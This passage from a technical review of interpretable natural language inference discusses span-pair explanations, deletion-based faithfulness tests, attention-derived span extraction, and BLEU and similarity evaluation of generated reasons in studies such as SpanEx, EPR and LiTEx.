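The strict rule was right every time it predicted entailment, but it missed about four in five of the actual entailments. The percentages imply that only 29 of the 149 pairs were entailments, so these figures are rough.

The classifier misses an entailment if it misjudges any one of the facts, so errors accumulate, but this doesn't explain the whole loss. It recognised 90.58 per cent of entailments with a single fact. If it were equally reliable on each of three facts, and its errors were independent, it would recognise about 74 per cent of entailments with three. Separating the facts probably makes some of them harder to judge. For example, a hypothesis about a girl swinging rather high on a swing produced the statement "The girl is rather high", which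 is odd without its context.

Huang gets better results by adding up each label's probabilities across the facts and choosing the label with the highest total, but this abandons the logic of the rule. For the boys at the beach, the totals would be 1.8 for entailment, 0.95 for contradiction and 0.25 for neutral. Two good matches would outweigh the contradiction, so the label would be entailment even though the boys cannot be playing and asleep at once. The list of decisions would then no longer justify the label.

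Larger language models have a similar problem. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) tested six models on 1,000 SNLI pairs, asking them to label each pair and, separately, to judge each fact in the hypothesis. GPT-4o labelled 88.5 per cent of the pairs correctly when it judged whole hypotheses, but applying the rule to its judgements of the facts gave the correct label for only 81.9 per cent. In about 12 per cent of pairs, its overall label was inconsistent with its judgements of the facts.

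Such conflicts cannot occur in SLR-NLI, because its span decisions determine its label. They can occur when a language model gives a label and a list of facts in separate answers. Even when the two agree, the model may not have used the facts to reach the label. Newer models may well be more consistent than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but greater consistency would not show that they used the facts.

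Another approach hides the sentences from the final classifier. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to convert both sentences into simple three-part statements, such as "child AtLocation outdoors", and adds related statements from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. A small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, then chooses the label from these statements alone.

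On SNLI, it got 89.7 per cent right, compared with 91.6 per cent for the same model reading the original sentences. On ANLI, the gap was 9 to 14 points. The statements omit details that ANLI hypotheses often depend on, such as the difference between "in 1953" and "since 1953".

In the premise of one pair, two girls play soccer in a park, and the hypothesis is that the children are outdoors. ConceptNet supplies the links that a girl is a child and that a park is outdoors. These links are effectively span relations, and Boufouss and colleagues present them as what makes the inference possible. But when they removed all the ConceptNet statements, accuracy on SNLI did not fall. They conclude that SNLI is too simple to need outside knowledge, though it seems more likely that the classifier had already learned that girls are children, and similar facts. A correct relation can be available to a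 model that does not need it, a difficulty Abzianidze also raised about "halt" and "treat".

The final step is also a neural network rather than a rule, so a reader can check every statement the classifier received but not how it combined them.

### Learning links between the two texts

The closest recent successor to EPR is the system in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026). Like EPR, it learns from sentence labels to predict relations between parts of the premise and parts of the hypothesis.

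The system translates each sentence into a logical formula made of small statements called atoms. For example, the premise might contain the atoms "dog runs" and "cat sleeps", and the hypothesis the atom "dog moves". A trained component, the linker, either connects each hypothesis atom to one premise atom by entailment or contradiction, or leaves it unconnected. In this example, it should record that "dog runs" entails "dog moves".

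A solver then determines the label by checking whether sets of logical statements can all be true at once. If the premise and the links cannot be true together with the denial of the hypothesis, the label is entailment. If they cannot be true together with the hypothesis, the label is contradiction. Otherwise, the label is neutral. When both sentences only list positive facts, this gives the same labels as the three-part rule. The solver can also handle formulas with "not", "or" and "if".

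Feng and Bikakis train the linker without annotated links. They take the set of links that the linker scores as most probable, along with every set that differs from it in one decision, and use the solver to find the label each set would produce. Training then makes the most probable set with the correct label more probable relative to the sets with other labels.

The system got 78.22 per cent of SNLI labels right. An ordinary classifier of the same size, trained on the same 30,000 pairs, got 85.23 per cent. On two sets of MNLI pairs, the difference was about 18 points.

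Feng and Bikakis also tested the linker directly on pairs of atoms with known relations. In the tests based on SNLI and MNLI, it recognised at least 96 per cent of the entailments but only 29 to 45 per cent of the neutral pairs, so it tended to find a relation between atoms that had none. The full system may avoid some of these errors, because a better candidate can replace a false link.

Feng and Bikakis warn that a correct label does not guarantee correct links. If one hypothesis atom is unconnected, for example, the pair usually stays neutral even if the linker adds false entailment links to the others. They examined 500 of the system's errors on SNLI and found a faulty decision about a link in 57.4 per cent of them. They did not examine correct predictions in the same way, so it is unclear how often the system reaches the right label through a false link.

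## Deletion tests of whether models use the marked spans

Most NLI models output only a label, not the spans they relied on. Researchers usually check which spans a model used by deleting words and measuring how much the prediction changes. If the spans that people connected in SpanEx matter to a model, deleting them should change its prediction more than deleting other words does. It is less clear whether this test can show that the model uses the relation between the spans.

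### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label for the full sentence pair $x$, and let $E$ be the set of marked words. Ray Choudhury and colleagues use two main measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus E),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(x_E)$$

Here $x\setminus E$ is the pair without the marked words, and $x_E$ contains only the marked words. Suppose a model gives the truck pair a 0.90 probability of entailment, and two highlights of three words each produce these invented results:

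| Marked words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "leans over" and "touching" | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| "an orange vest" | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

"Leans over" and "touching" score better on both measures. The second measure's name is confusing because a lower score means the marked words are closer to sufficient.

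A highlight can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the SpanEx example about two women running and two men walking, a model that uses both contrasts might keep its prediction when it is given only "women" and "men". It might also keep its prediction when those words are deleted, because "running" and "walking" still conflict.

When a method ranks words or spans, researchers usually delete the top one, then the top two, and so on, and average the results. Ray Choudhury and colleagues could not do this with the human annotations because the SpanEx annotators did not rank their span pairs. They also used a third measure, post-hoc accuracy, which is how often the model is still correct when given only the marked words.

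### Word counts and damaged sentences

The top item in a ranking may be one word, a pair of words or a pair of long spans, and deleting more words usually changes a prediction more, so a direct comparison would favour the long spans. Ray Choudhury and colleagues therefore divided each score by the number of words deleted, and drew the lengths of their random spans from the same distribution as those of the human spans.

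Dividing by the number of deleted words does not make long and short spans fully comparable, because a probability cannot fall below zero. If deleting two words lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5, the score is 0.2 per word. If deleting eight words lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is only 0.1 per word, although the total effect is twice as large. Sun and colleagues instead equalise the number of words by counting the distinct words in the top span pairs and taking that many from the top of each of the other rankings.

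*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) points out that a deletion can also produce a sentence unlike anything in the model's training data. Without "touching", the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck" becomes "A man is a truck". A model may change its label because this new hypothesis is false or strange, rather than because it used "touching" to reach the original label. Sun and colleagues replace words with a mask symbol, which at least shows that something is missing. Random deletions are a useful comparison because they damage sentences too, but removing a verb usually does more damage than removing an adjective.

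### Human span pairs against random pairs

Ray Choudhury and colleagues fine-tuned six models from the BERT and RoBERTa families on SNLI or FEVER, then tested them by comparing human span pairs with two baselines. One baseline had a random span from each text, and the other combined a human premise span with a random hypothesis span. The half-random baseline matters more, because human pairs could beat fully random ones even if the models used only the premise span.

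The table shows comprehensiveness per word on SNLI, averaged over models and annotators. The relations are those that should matter most for each label.

| Label and relation | Human pair, small spans | Human pair, large spans | Half-random pair | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: antonym | 0.215 | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Neutral: hypernym in the premise | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
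| Entailment: hypernym in the hypothesis | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| Entailment: synonym | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.076 | 0.042 |

For contradiction and neutral pairs, deleting the human spans had the largest effect. Within contradictions, small antonym pairs scored 0.215 and small synonym pairs 0.009, so the models depended much more on conflicting words than on agreeing ones.

The detailed scores include random baselines only for large spans. If Ray Choudhury and colleagues compared the small human spans with these baselines, dividing by the number of words gave the small spans an advantage. The results for large SNLI spans are therefore a fairer test, and they still favour the human pairs for two of the three labels.

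The exception is entailment, where the half-random pair beat both relevant relations and large human pairs did worse even than fully random ones. Ray Choudhury and colleagues don't explain this, but a model that understood the sentences perfectly could produce the same result, because an entailment can survive the deletion of two spans that belong together but fail when the deleted spans don't. For example, deleting "dog" from the premise "A dog runs" and "animal" from the hypothesis "An animal runs" leaves words that still match. Deleting "dog" from the premise and "runs" from the hypothesis leaves a premise that no longer supports "animal".

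This probably isn't the whole explanation, because small hypernym pairs beat the half-random baseline for entailment in FEVER. But it means a low score for entailment is poor evidence that a model ignores the pair. The problem is less serious for contradictions, because deleting the only antonyms removes the conflict.

For large FEVER spans, the half-random baseline had the highest comprehensiveness under all three labels. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspect that the long human spans contain many irrelevant words. The antonym spans in FEVER average 6.48 words, compared with 4.43 in SNLI.

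Their summary combines two datasets, three labels, two span sizes and three measures, which makes 36 rankings. A relevant relation had the best score in 23 of them (64 per cent), was in the better half in another 11, and was in the worse half in two. Random orderings would put a relevant relation first about 30 per cent of the time, so the result is clearly better than chance. The chance rate is fairly high because two kinds of span count as relevant for entailment and for neutral, and the shortest rankings have only four entries. A relevant relation had the best score in 14 of the 18 rankings for small spans and nine of the 18 for large spans. Only the rankings for large spans included the random baselines.

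Models also depended more on the relevant pairs chosen by all three annotators. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that models and people have the same inductive biases, meaning they tend to favour the same kinds of evidence. A more modest explanation is that pairs chosen by all three are more likely to contain the words that decide the label.

They draw a similar conclusion from two BERT models that depended less than the others on the relevant relations in FEVER. These two models had F1 scores of 68.9 and 46.8 per cent on the annotated pairs, while the others scored over 81. However, the test measures the probability of the label the model predicted, whereas the annotators marked spans to explain the correct label. When a model is wrong, there is little reason to expect its prediction to depend on their spans.

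### Two important words or one relation

The half-random baseline can show that both spans matter. Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tested the reverse, combining a human hypothesis span with a random premise span, and found similar trends. But a model could use both spans without comparing them. For example, it might have learned that "women" in a premise and "men" in a hypothesis each make contradiction slightly more likely, and add the two effects.

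Deletion also ignores how the spans are paired, so the test treats a list of span relations as a highlight. Suppose an annotator wrongly paired "women" with "walking" and "running" with "men". Deleting both pairs would remove the same four words as the correct annotation and give the same score. Calling the pairs synonyms wouldn't change the score either, because the model never receives the relation's name. The name affects only how researchers group the pairs when they report results.

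Separate deletions give more information. For two spans $a$ and $b$, a simple measure of their interaction is

$$I(a,b)=p(x)-p(x\setminus a)-p(x\setminus b)+p(x\setminus\{a,b\})$$

| Invented model | Full pair | Without $a$ | Without $b$ | Without both | Comprehensiveness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two separate effects | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Needs both spans | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

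The two models have the same comprehensiveness, but only one treats the spans as a unit. Kim, Jang and Allan (2020) likewise warn in *Explaining Text Matching on Neural Natural Language Inference* that deleting several words together can have a very different effect from deleting them separately.

Even a large interaction does not identify the relation between the words, so replacing words would be more informative than deleting them. If a model compares "women" with "men", changing "women" to "ladies" should preserve the contradiction, while changing it to "men" should remove that conflict. Several such replacements could test whether the model responds to the relation or only to particular words.

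### Recovering human highlights from models

Before SpanEx, researchers mostly asked whether the words that mattered to an NLI model were the ones that people had highlighted. In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) compared the words picked by several methods with the e-SNLI highlights. LIME deletes words and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. Anchors substitutes words and looks for a set that is enough to keep the prediction stable. The attention methods mark words that the model weights heavily.

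| Method | Premise F1 (%) | Hypothesis F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 19.6 | 39.9 |
| Attention with extra training objectives | 22.2 | 57.8 |
| Anchors | 27.1 | 58.0 |
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 |
| Model trained on human highlights | 55.7 | 65.4 |

Thorne and colleagues also report that marking every word had a precision of 18.5 per cent for premises and 35.2 per cent for hypotheses. Because this method finds all the highlighted words, its F1 would be about 31 per cent for premises and 52 per cent for hypotheses. Both attention methods and Anchors therefore did worse on premises than marking every word would.

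The model trained on human highlights scored best, but it tended to mark words that are common in highlights, such as "man", "woman" and "dog", and often missed the words specific to a sentence pair. A good overlap score can therefore come partly from learning which words annotators often highlight. Thorne and colleagues concluded that explanations of NLI predictions should show how words in the two sentences are related, for example as synonyms or as a specific term and a more general one.

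Kim and colleagues assigned words one of three roles: "match" for information the two sentences share, "mismatch" for unsupported information in the hypothesis, and "conflict" for words that create a contradiction. These roles are more informative than a plain highlight, but they don't show which word conflicts with which.

Kim and colleagues assigned the roles without human labels by deleting short runs of words and training part of BERT to predict which deletions would change the label most. On e-SNLI, the trained part had an F1 of 60.9 per cent for premises and 66.0 per cent for hypotheses, both higher than LIME's. But its recall for hypotheses was 100 per cent and its precision was 49.2 per cent, so it may have marked almost every word in them.

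It also did well when they deleted words from 2,000 contradictory pairs in the order of its "conflict" scores. Accuracy fell much faster than with LIME and the other methods. This shows that it learned to predict the effects of deletion, as they had trained it to do, but is weaker evidence that people would find its explanations better.

### Extracting span pairs from attention

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tried to find the span pairs that a model itself connects. They used attention weights, which control how much the representation of one word draws on each of the others. A model has many sets of these weights, called heads. The method has five steps:

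1. Choose the head in the last layer that appears to contribute most to the label.
2. Keep only the weights between a premise word and a hypothesis word.
3. Divide the words into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups.
4. Join neighbouring words in a group into spans, and pair each premise span with each hypothesis span.
5. Score each pair by adding up the attention weights between its words.

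The third step uses the Louvain algorithm, which biologists and sociologists use to find communities in large networks. Each word starts in its own group. The algorithm then moves word $i$ into a neighbouring group $C$ if this increases a quantity called modularity. The gain is

$$\Delta Q=\frac{w_{iC}}{m}-\frac{s_i\,R_C+r_i\,S_C}{m^2}$$

where $w_{iC}$ is the attention between the word and the group, and $m$ is the total attention. The word sends $s_i$ and receives $r_i$, while the group sends $S_C$ and receives $R_C$. The second fraction is the connection to expect by chance, so a word joins a group only if their connection is stronger than that.

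Models kept much more of their accuracy when they saw only the top three span pairs than when they saw only random pairs. However, deleting the top three changed predictions less than deleting the baseline pairs did. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the pairs are often sufficient but not always comprehensive.

Some of the extracted pairs make sense. For a contradiction between a tan girl and a boy, the top pair was "One tan girl" and "a boy". For a family feeling the ocean waves and a family at the beach, it was "ocean waves" and "beach". Other pairs do not make sense, such as "feeling" and "is" for a contradiction, or "while" and "watches" for a neutral example.

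Like other scored pairs, these have no label naming the relation, which Ray Choudhury and colleagues list as a limitation. They judged the "tan girl" pair correct because they recognised the antonyms themselves.

### Words, word pairs and span pairs

Sun and colleagues compared explanations that score single words, pairs of words, and pairs of spans. They calculated each kind of score with three methods: Shapley values (which average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words), attention, and integrated gradients. They used each method with two models, BERT and BART, on two datasets, SNLI and FEVER, for a total of 12 comparisons.

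Single words had the best comprehensiveness in seven comparisons, word pairs in five and span pairs in none. Spans often include words such as "a" that contribute little to the prediction but still count towards the number of words deleted. Span pairs had the best sufficiency in seven comparisons and single words in three. On FEVER, however, neither word pairs nor span pairs reliably beat random pairs on sufficiency.

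The other tests measured agreement with human annotations, simulatability and complexity. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's output. Sun and colleagues used a second model instead of a person, and measured how much its F1 improved when it received the explanations. Complexity is the entropy of the importance scores,

$$-\sum_i P_i\ln P_i$$

where $P_i$ is an item's share of the total importance. It is low when a few items have most of the importance. The table gives the range over the three methods for BERT on SNLI, with random results in brackets.

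| | Agreement on words (%) | Agreement on pairs (%) | Simulatability gain (F1 points) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 70.7 to 77.6 (76.3) | Not applicable | 1.0 to 2.7 | 1.64 to 2.08 |
| Word pairs | 73.2 to 79.6 (75.0) | 29.0 to 37.0 (23.4) | 0.6 to 1.9 | 1.43 to 2.30 |
| Span pairs | 75.6 to 78.3 (77.0) | 30.2 to 57.4 (33.8) | 2.0 to 4.2 | 1.11 to 2.10 |

Agreement on words is almost useless as a test here, because random choices score about 76 per cent. The human span pairs presumably cover most of the words, so few choices can be wrong. Agreement on pairs is more informative. Attention-based span pairs scored 57.4 per cent, far above random, but Shapley-based pairs scored 30.2 per cent, slightly below random. On FEVER with the same model, the best score for span pairs was only 28.1 per cent. Models' importance scores can therefore identify the right words without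 connecting them as people do.

Span pairs did best on simulatability. Sun and colleagues count nine wins out of 12, although their detailed results show ten. In these tests, the inputs had numbered symbols around the important words, and the two halves of a pair shared a number, so simulatability is one of the few tests here in which the pairing can affect the score. When Sun and colleagues instead listed the explanations after the sentences, span pairs won eight times, but only two of those wins were with BERT.

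The gain need not come from a better understanding of the model, because the second model also received explanations for the test pairs, and each explanation depended on the prediction the second model had to guess. Jacovi and Goldberg found with film reviews that the positions of marked words can reveal a label. Sun and colleagues think providing the explanations is safe because they contain only words from the input.

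Complexity measures only how evenly importance is spread. One pair of long spans may have lower entropy than three single words but still be harder for someone to understand.

Sun's later PhD thesis offers some further evidence that pairs are useful for NLI. Its G-TEx system gives a model its own highlights to guide it in writing a reason. To test the reasons, researchers insert a word that changes the model's prediction and check whether the reason mentions it. On e-SNLI, word pairs and span pairs improved the reasons more than single words did. Single words worked best on a task about which of two statements makes sense, which fits the idea that pairs help when the answer depends on comparing two texts.

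In another experiment in the thesis, models answered questions using passages that sometimes contradicted what they had learned in training. In those cases, the answer showed whether a model had relied on the passage or on its training. Highlights with high faithfulness scores in deletion tests did not necessarily identify which source the model had used.

### Highlights that language models give for their own predictions

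A user can ask a current language model to label the truck pair and highlight the words that decided the label. The model generates this highlight as text, so it may list the words that people would normally choose even if its label depended on something else.

Much of the work on highlights from large models doesn't test whether the models use the marked words, because the model explains a label it was given. Popovič and Färber collected highlights of this kind from a language model to train JEDI. In *LiTEx*, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B wrote reasons with the help of highlights. Their reasons resembled human ones about as closely with model-made highlights as with human highlights, although Llama's became less similar. Neither study shows which words a model uses for its own predictions.

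*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* cites a 2024 study in which importance scores calculated from a model were more faithful, and closer to human highlights, than the explanations the model gave when prompted. Larger and newer models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text to change their own decision. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits focused more on the evidence that people had marked.

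Such edits have an advantage over deletion because they can leave a normal sentence. If "leans over" becomes "walks past" in the truck pair and the model switches to neutral, the new label can't be due to a gap in the text. Deletion results are especially hard to interpret with large models, which may guess a missing word from its context or choose neutral because the sentence is incomplete.

In the same study, prompting models with rationales made their edits smaller and closer to human judgement, but less faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, also consider models' self-explanations highly plausible but of doubtful faithfulness. They argue, though, that these can still help people decide what to do.

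## Experiments that compare highlights with richer annotations

Researchers also judge annotations by how well they help a text generator explain its answer to an NLI pair. They give the generator a pair with a highlight, then the same pair with a richer annotation, and compare how closely its explanations match those that people wrote. If highlights leave out something important, the richer annotation should bring the explanations closer to the human ones. This test requires the annotation to be the only difference between the two conditions, but every existing experiment also changes something else.

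### Highlights and phrase relations in one generator

Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using e-SNLI and T5-small, a language model with 60 million parameters. They trained one version of T5-small on the sentence pairs alone, one with the human highlights added, and one with the phrase relations that their classifier, EPR, predicted.

In one pair, the premise is that some dogs are running on a deserted beach, and the hypothesis is that there is only one dog at the beach. EPR predicted that "on a deserted beach" entails "at the beach" and that "some dogs" contradicts "only one dog". Each prediction becomes a vector that combines the two phrases with the name of the relation, and T5 weighs these vectors as it writes each word. It gave the contradiction 61 per cent of the weight and wrote "Some dogs is more than one dog."

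The scores measure word overlap with the human reasons. SacreBLEU differs from BLEU mainly in how it divides text into words.

| Extra information | BLEU, two human reasons | BLEU, three human reasons | SacreBLEU, two human reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.75 | 36.78 | 31.74 |
| Human highlights and the correct label | 27.91 | 36.90 | 32.20 |
| Predicted phrase relations | 29.91 | 38.30 | 33.96 |

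When outputs were compared with two human reasons, highlights raised BLEU by 0.16 points and phrase relations raised it by 2.16. The second gain is large for this task. In an earlier system that Wu and colleagues cite, increasing the model from 220 million to 11 billion parameters raised SacreBLEU by only 1.3 points.

Some differences between the conditions favoured highlights. The version of T5 that received highlights also received the correct label, while the version with phrase relations received neither. The e-SNLI rules should have helped too, because workers' written reasons had to include at least half of the words they highlighted, so the highlights partly reveal which words those reasons contain. A gain of 0.16 is surprisingly small given these advantages. T5 may already have been able to guess the important words, or it may have made poor use of the highlights in the form it received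 them.

Other differences favoured the phrase relations. EPR tries to account for every phrase with real content, whereas a highlight covers only a few words. Its phrase vectors come from Sentence-BERT, which had already been trained on other data to recognise paraphrases, so that training may explain part of the gain. Wu and colleagues also didn't test a version with the paired phrases but without the names of the relations, so we can't tell whether T5 benefited from the pairing of "some dogs" with "only one dog" or from the label marking the two as conflicting.

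### Why BLEU is weak evidence

BLEU counts how many sequences of one, two, three and four words in the generated text also occur in a human reference. If $p_n$ is the share of matching sequences of length $n$, the score is

$$\text{BLEU}=b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $b$ is a penalty for texts that are too short. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

The score is insensitive to meaning. The human reason for the truck pair is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." Inserting "not" before "touching" makes the reason wrong, but 12 of its 13 words still match the original. "Leaning on something requires contact with it" is a good reason, but it shares only the word "it" with the human one.

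Camburu and colleagues used BLEU to score the third human explanation of each test pair against the other two and got 22.51. A model that predicted a label and wrote an explanation for it scored 22.40, although only 34.68 per cent of its explanations were correct in a sample they graded by hand. About 90 per cent of the human explanations in e-SNLI are correct, so the BLEU scores were nearly the same despite a large difference in accuracy. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for evaluating explanations.

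All three of Wu and colleagues' versions of T5 scored at least five points higher than the human explanation. This is probably because they learned the typical phrasing of e-SNLI reasons, which an individual worker's explanation may not match, rather than because they explain better than people do.

BLEU may still be useful for comparing similar models. Camburu and colleagues also trained two models to write a reason before predicting a label. One of them used attention to individual words in the two sentences.

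| Source of the reasons | BLEU | Correct reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that gives a label and a reason | 22.40 | 34.68 |
| Model that writes the reason first | 24.14 | 49.8 |
| The same with attention | 27.58 | 64.27 |
| Third human explanation | 22.51 | Not graded |

BLEU and correctness rise together across the three models. Three models is a small sample, but a two-point BLEU gain between versions of T5 probably reflects some real improvement. Wu and colleagues did not grade the reasons by hand, so it is unclear how many more were correct.

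### Pairs without named relations

The G-TEx system from Sun's thesis nearly supplies the missing condition. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave the same generator single words, word pairs or span pairs, all without named relations. The annotations came from a model's attention weights, not from people. An extra layer in the generator passed information between the connected words.

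A reason counts as unfaithful here if it does not mention an inserted word that changed the predicted label. The table shows results for a larger version of T5 on e-SNLI. The last column is for a simpler method, which listed the important words after the input.

| Annotation | SacreBLEU, extra layer | Unfaithful, extra layer (%) | Unfaithful, words listed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.43 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
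| Single words | 16.43 | 11.1 | 14.7 |
| Word pairs | 16.44 | 11.0 | 20.6 |
| Span pairs | 16.28 | 10.1 | 13.2 |

With the extra layer, all three annotations helped, but pairs did not bring the reasons closer to human ones than single words did. The pairs' advantage in faithfulness is also doubtful, because the three annotations differ by about one percentage point at most, less than the standard deviation between runs. The same is true when BART replaces T5.

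This makes it a little more likely that the relation names, and not just the pairing, helped in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The inference is weak because the two systems differ in many other ways and a model's attention may pair the wrong words.

The way the generator received the annotation mattered more than the type of annotation. Word pairs reduced unfaithful reasons from 17.7 to 11.0 per cent when they were supplied through the extra layer, but raised them to 20.6 per cent when supplied as a list. Highlights can therefore produce a poor result because they were supplied in an unhelpful form.

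### Types of reason as prompts

*LiTEx* compares highlights with its eight types of reason. The researchers gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama-3.3-70B 1,002 e-SNLI pairs with their labels and asked for all possible explanations. Some prompts included a highlight, either as a list of word positions or as asterisks around the words. Other prompts described the types of reason, and the model chose which ones applied, either in the same prompt or in a separate step.

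The researchers scored each generated explanation by its similarity to the closest human explanation. They converted the explanations into vectors and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction.

| Added to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v3 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.556 | 0.428 | 0.466 |
| Model's own highlights, as positions | 0.554 | 0.464 | 0.367 |
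| Model's own highlights, in the text | 0.555 | 0.447 | 0.400 |
| Human highlights, as positions | 0.549 | 0.463 | 0.453 |
| Human highlights, in the text | 0.519 | 0.551 | 0.499 |
| Types of reason, two steps | 0.593 | 0.544 | 0.609 |
| Types of reason, one prompt | 0.608 | 0.556 | 0.505 |

The main results in *LiTEx* include only the models' own highlights, given as positions, and the paper suggests that highlighting alone may not give a model enough information. The results with human highlights, in an appendix, are more mixed. When these highlights were marked in the text, they helped DeepSeek almost as much as the types of reason did and helped Llama slightly, but they made GPT-4o's explanations less similar to human ones. *LiTEx* describes the difference between giving positions and marking the text as minor, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's scores of 0.463 and 0.551.

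The measures also disagree. Human highlights in the text raised Llama's semantic similarity but cut its BLEU score from 4.6 to 2.4.

Word positions are an awkward format for a language model because it has to count words to use them. In the earlier pair about a person near a pile of coconuts, one generated explanation concerns the "pile of coconuts on the ground", but the premise positions listed with it are 6 and 7. Under the counting rule in the prompt that asked for highlights, these are a comma and the word "standing". If such errors are common, the experiment partly tests how well models count.

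The types of reason did better overall, even though the models chose the types themselves and so got no human judgement about each pair from them. The prompts listed ways to explain a label, and *LiTEx* describes them as also containing an example of each type. The template for the two-step version includes a human explanation, but the template for the single prompt has only descriptions. The highlight prompts had no example explanations, so some of the gain, at least in the two-step version, could come from showing the models how e-SNLI workers write. Adding the same examples to the highlight prompts would test this.

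A type of reason is also different from a relation between spans. Labeling an explanation "semantic" does not identify "leans over" and "touching" as the spans to connect, or specify that the first implies the second. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models benefit from guidance about kinds of explanation than that highlights need named relations.

### How many human reasons the models find

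A model could score well on similarity by repeating one common reason, so *LiTEx* also measures coverage. For each pair, the researchers placed the human and model explanations on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and drew the smallest convex shape containing all the model's explanations. Coverage is full if every human explanation falls inside the shape and partial if at least one does.

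| Model | Added to the prompt | Full coverage (%) | Partial coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nothing | 1.9 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o | Highlights | 1.1 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o | Types of reason | 10.7 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | Nothing | 4.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | Highlights | 2.3 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | Types of reason | 17.8 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nothing | 1.7 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Highlights | 0.5 | 8.2 |
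| Llama-3.3-70B | Types of reason | 16.7 | 65.2 |

Lower coverage with highlights is unsurprising, because a model prompted to focus on "young" is less likely to mention that the woman may not be the child's mother. The models in this experiment also produced the highlights themselves.

The advantage of the types is harder to interpret, because a prompt that asks for several types of reason spreads the explanations out, and a larger shape contains more of the map whether or not the explanations are good. When the prompt included types, GPT-4o found more of the human reasons mainly because its explanations covered a larger area. The share of the human area inside the model's shape rose from 16.5 to 49.3 per cent, while the share of the model's shape that overlapped with the human area stayed almost the same, at 5.7 and 5.6 per cent.

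Many of the additional explanations are probably valid. An annotator checked 8,373 explanations that GPT-4o wrote in the two-step version and judged that 98 per cent fitted the label and 84 per cent fitted the intended type. The human set has only about three explanations per pair, so some good reasons are bound to be missing from it.

All three models date from 2024. Newer models may need less guidance, but nobody seems to have directly replicated this experiment or Wu and colleagues' with them.

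### Highlights as training material for classifiers

Older work asked whether highlights help a classifier choose the right label. One method is to train the classifier to pay attention to the marked words, as Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) did in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*. Let $e_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is marked and 0 if it isn't. The target for the attention on that word, $d_i$, and the quantity that training minimises are

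$$d_i=\frac{e_i}{\sum_k e_k},\qquad L=L_{\text{label}}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i(a_{hi}-d_i)^2$$

where $a_{hi}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to word $i$, $H$ is the number of heads under supervision, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of this second term. If the marked words in the truck pair are "leans", "over" and "touching", each has a target of one third. The classifier sees no annotations during testing.

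| Test set | BERT accuracy (%) | With attention training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI, harder pairs | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 |

The gains are small but statistically significant over 25 runs, except on ANLI. Training on shuffled marks gave 89.50 per cent on SNLI, worse than no attention training, so the gains depend on marking the right words. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, the gain on SNLI was only 0.1 points.

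The same experiments also compare highlights with written reasons. On the SNLI development set, highlights raised accuracy by 0.52 points, written reasons by 0.46, and the two together by 0.57. However, the method first turned each reason into a highlight by marking the words of the sentence pair that occurred in it, so the results compare two ways of choosing words and don't show that written reasons add little. For the truck pair, this conversion drops "implies", the word that connects the two actions.

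Carton, Kanoria and Tan had more mixed results in *What to Learn, and How* (2021). They report that earlier attempts to train on highlights had generally not improved accuracy much. Their methods, which gave more weight to useful highlights and to finding all the marked words, improved accuracy by 3 per cent on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, but by only 0.4 per cent on e-SNLI.

The length of the texts probably explains part of this difference. A MultiRC text averages 336 words, 52 of them highlighted, so highlights save the model a long search. Showing BERT only the highlighted text raised its accuracy from 68 to 74 per cent without further training. An e-SNLI pair has only about 24 words, so the model has little to search through. The difficulty lies more in how the words are related, which highlights do not record.

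Carton and colleagues also found that a model trained on e-SNLI highlights could predict the label from the highlighted words with nearly 100 per cent accuracy. They think the probable cause is that annotators were given different highlighting rules for each label. High accuracy from highlighted words alone is therefore not evidence that the words explain the label.

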